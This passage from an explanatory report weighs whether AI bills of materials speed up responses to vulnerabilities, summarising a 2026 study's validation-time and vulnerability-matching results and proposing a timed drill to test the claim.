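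Much of this burden is avoidable. A training program can record file names, hashes, versions and settings with almost no overhead, as AIBoMGen does. The insurer's small supplier could have listed its invoice datasets in a text file. It is reasonable to expect such records from anyone who sells a model, but not a cryptographic proof that takes days to compute.

### Whether anyone fixes problems faster

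ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that an AIBOM reduces response times to vulnerabilities and security breaches, but gives no figures. CISA makes a similar claim about ordinary SBOMs, also without figures.

Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, come closer to measuring the benefit. Their system is for secure research environments, where scientists analyse sensitive data such as medical records. It records the model and its software before, during and after each analysis, hashes the results, and searches public databases for known flaws in the software. Analysts using the system took an average of 41 minutes to validate an analysis, down from 110.

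The system also matched 6,520 software components from 17 analyses with 181 known vulnerabilities. About 96% of its matches were correct, and it found about 91% of the vulnerabilities it should have found. It missed some because software had loaded unlisted components. The researchers also used the records to rebuild the software at four sites and got exact copies at three of them.

Saving analysts an hour is useful, but the researchers did not test whether it leads to fewer vulnerabilities or faster repairs. They ran the system under controlled conditions, partly by replaying earlier work, and did not follow organisations over time. The vulnerabilities were also ordinary software flaws, which public databases list by component and version. A poisoned dataset may never appear in such a database, in which case there is no entry to match against the AIBOM.

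The tests of AIBoMGen, TAIBOM and verifiable fine-tuning checked whether a record is accurate or hard to forge. They didn't measure whether records speed up the response either. To find out, researchers could give AIBOMs to half of a group of security teams, tell all the teams as a drill that a dataset has been compromised, and time how long each team takes to find every system that uses it.
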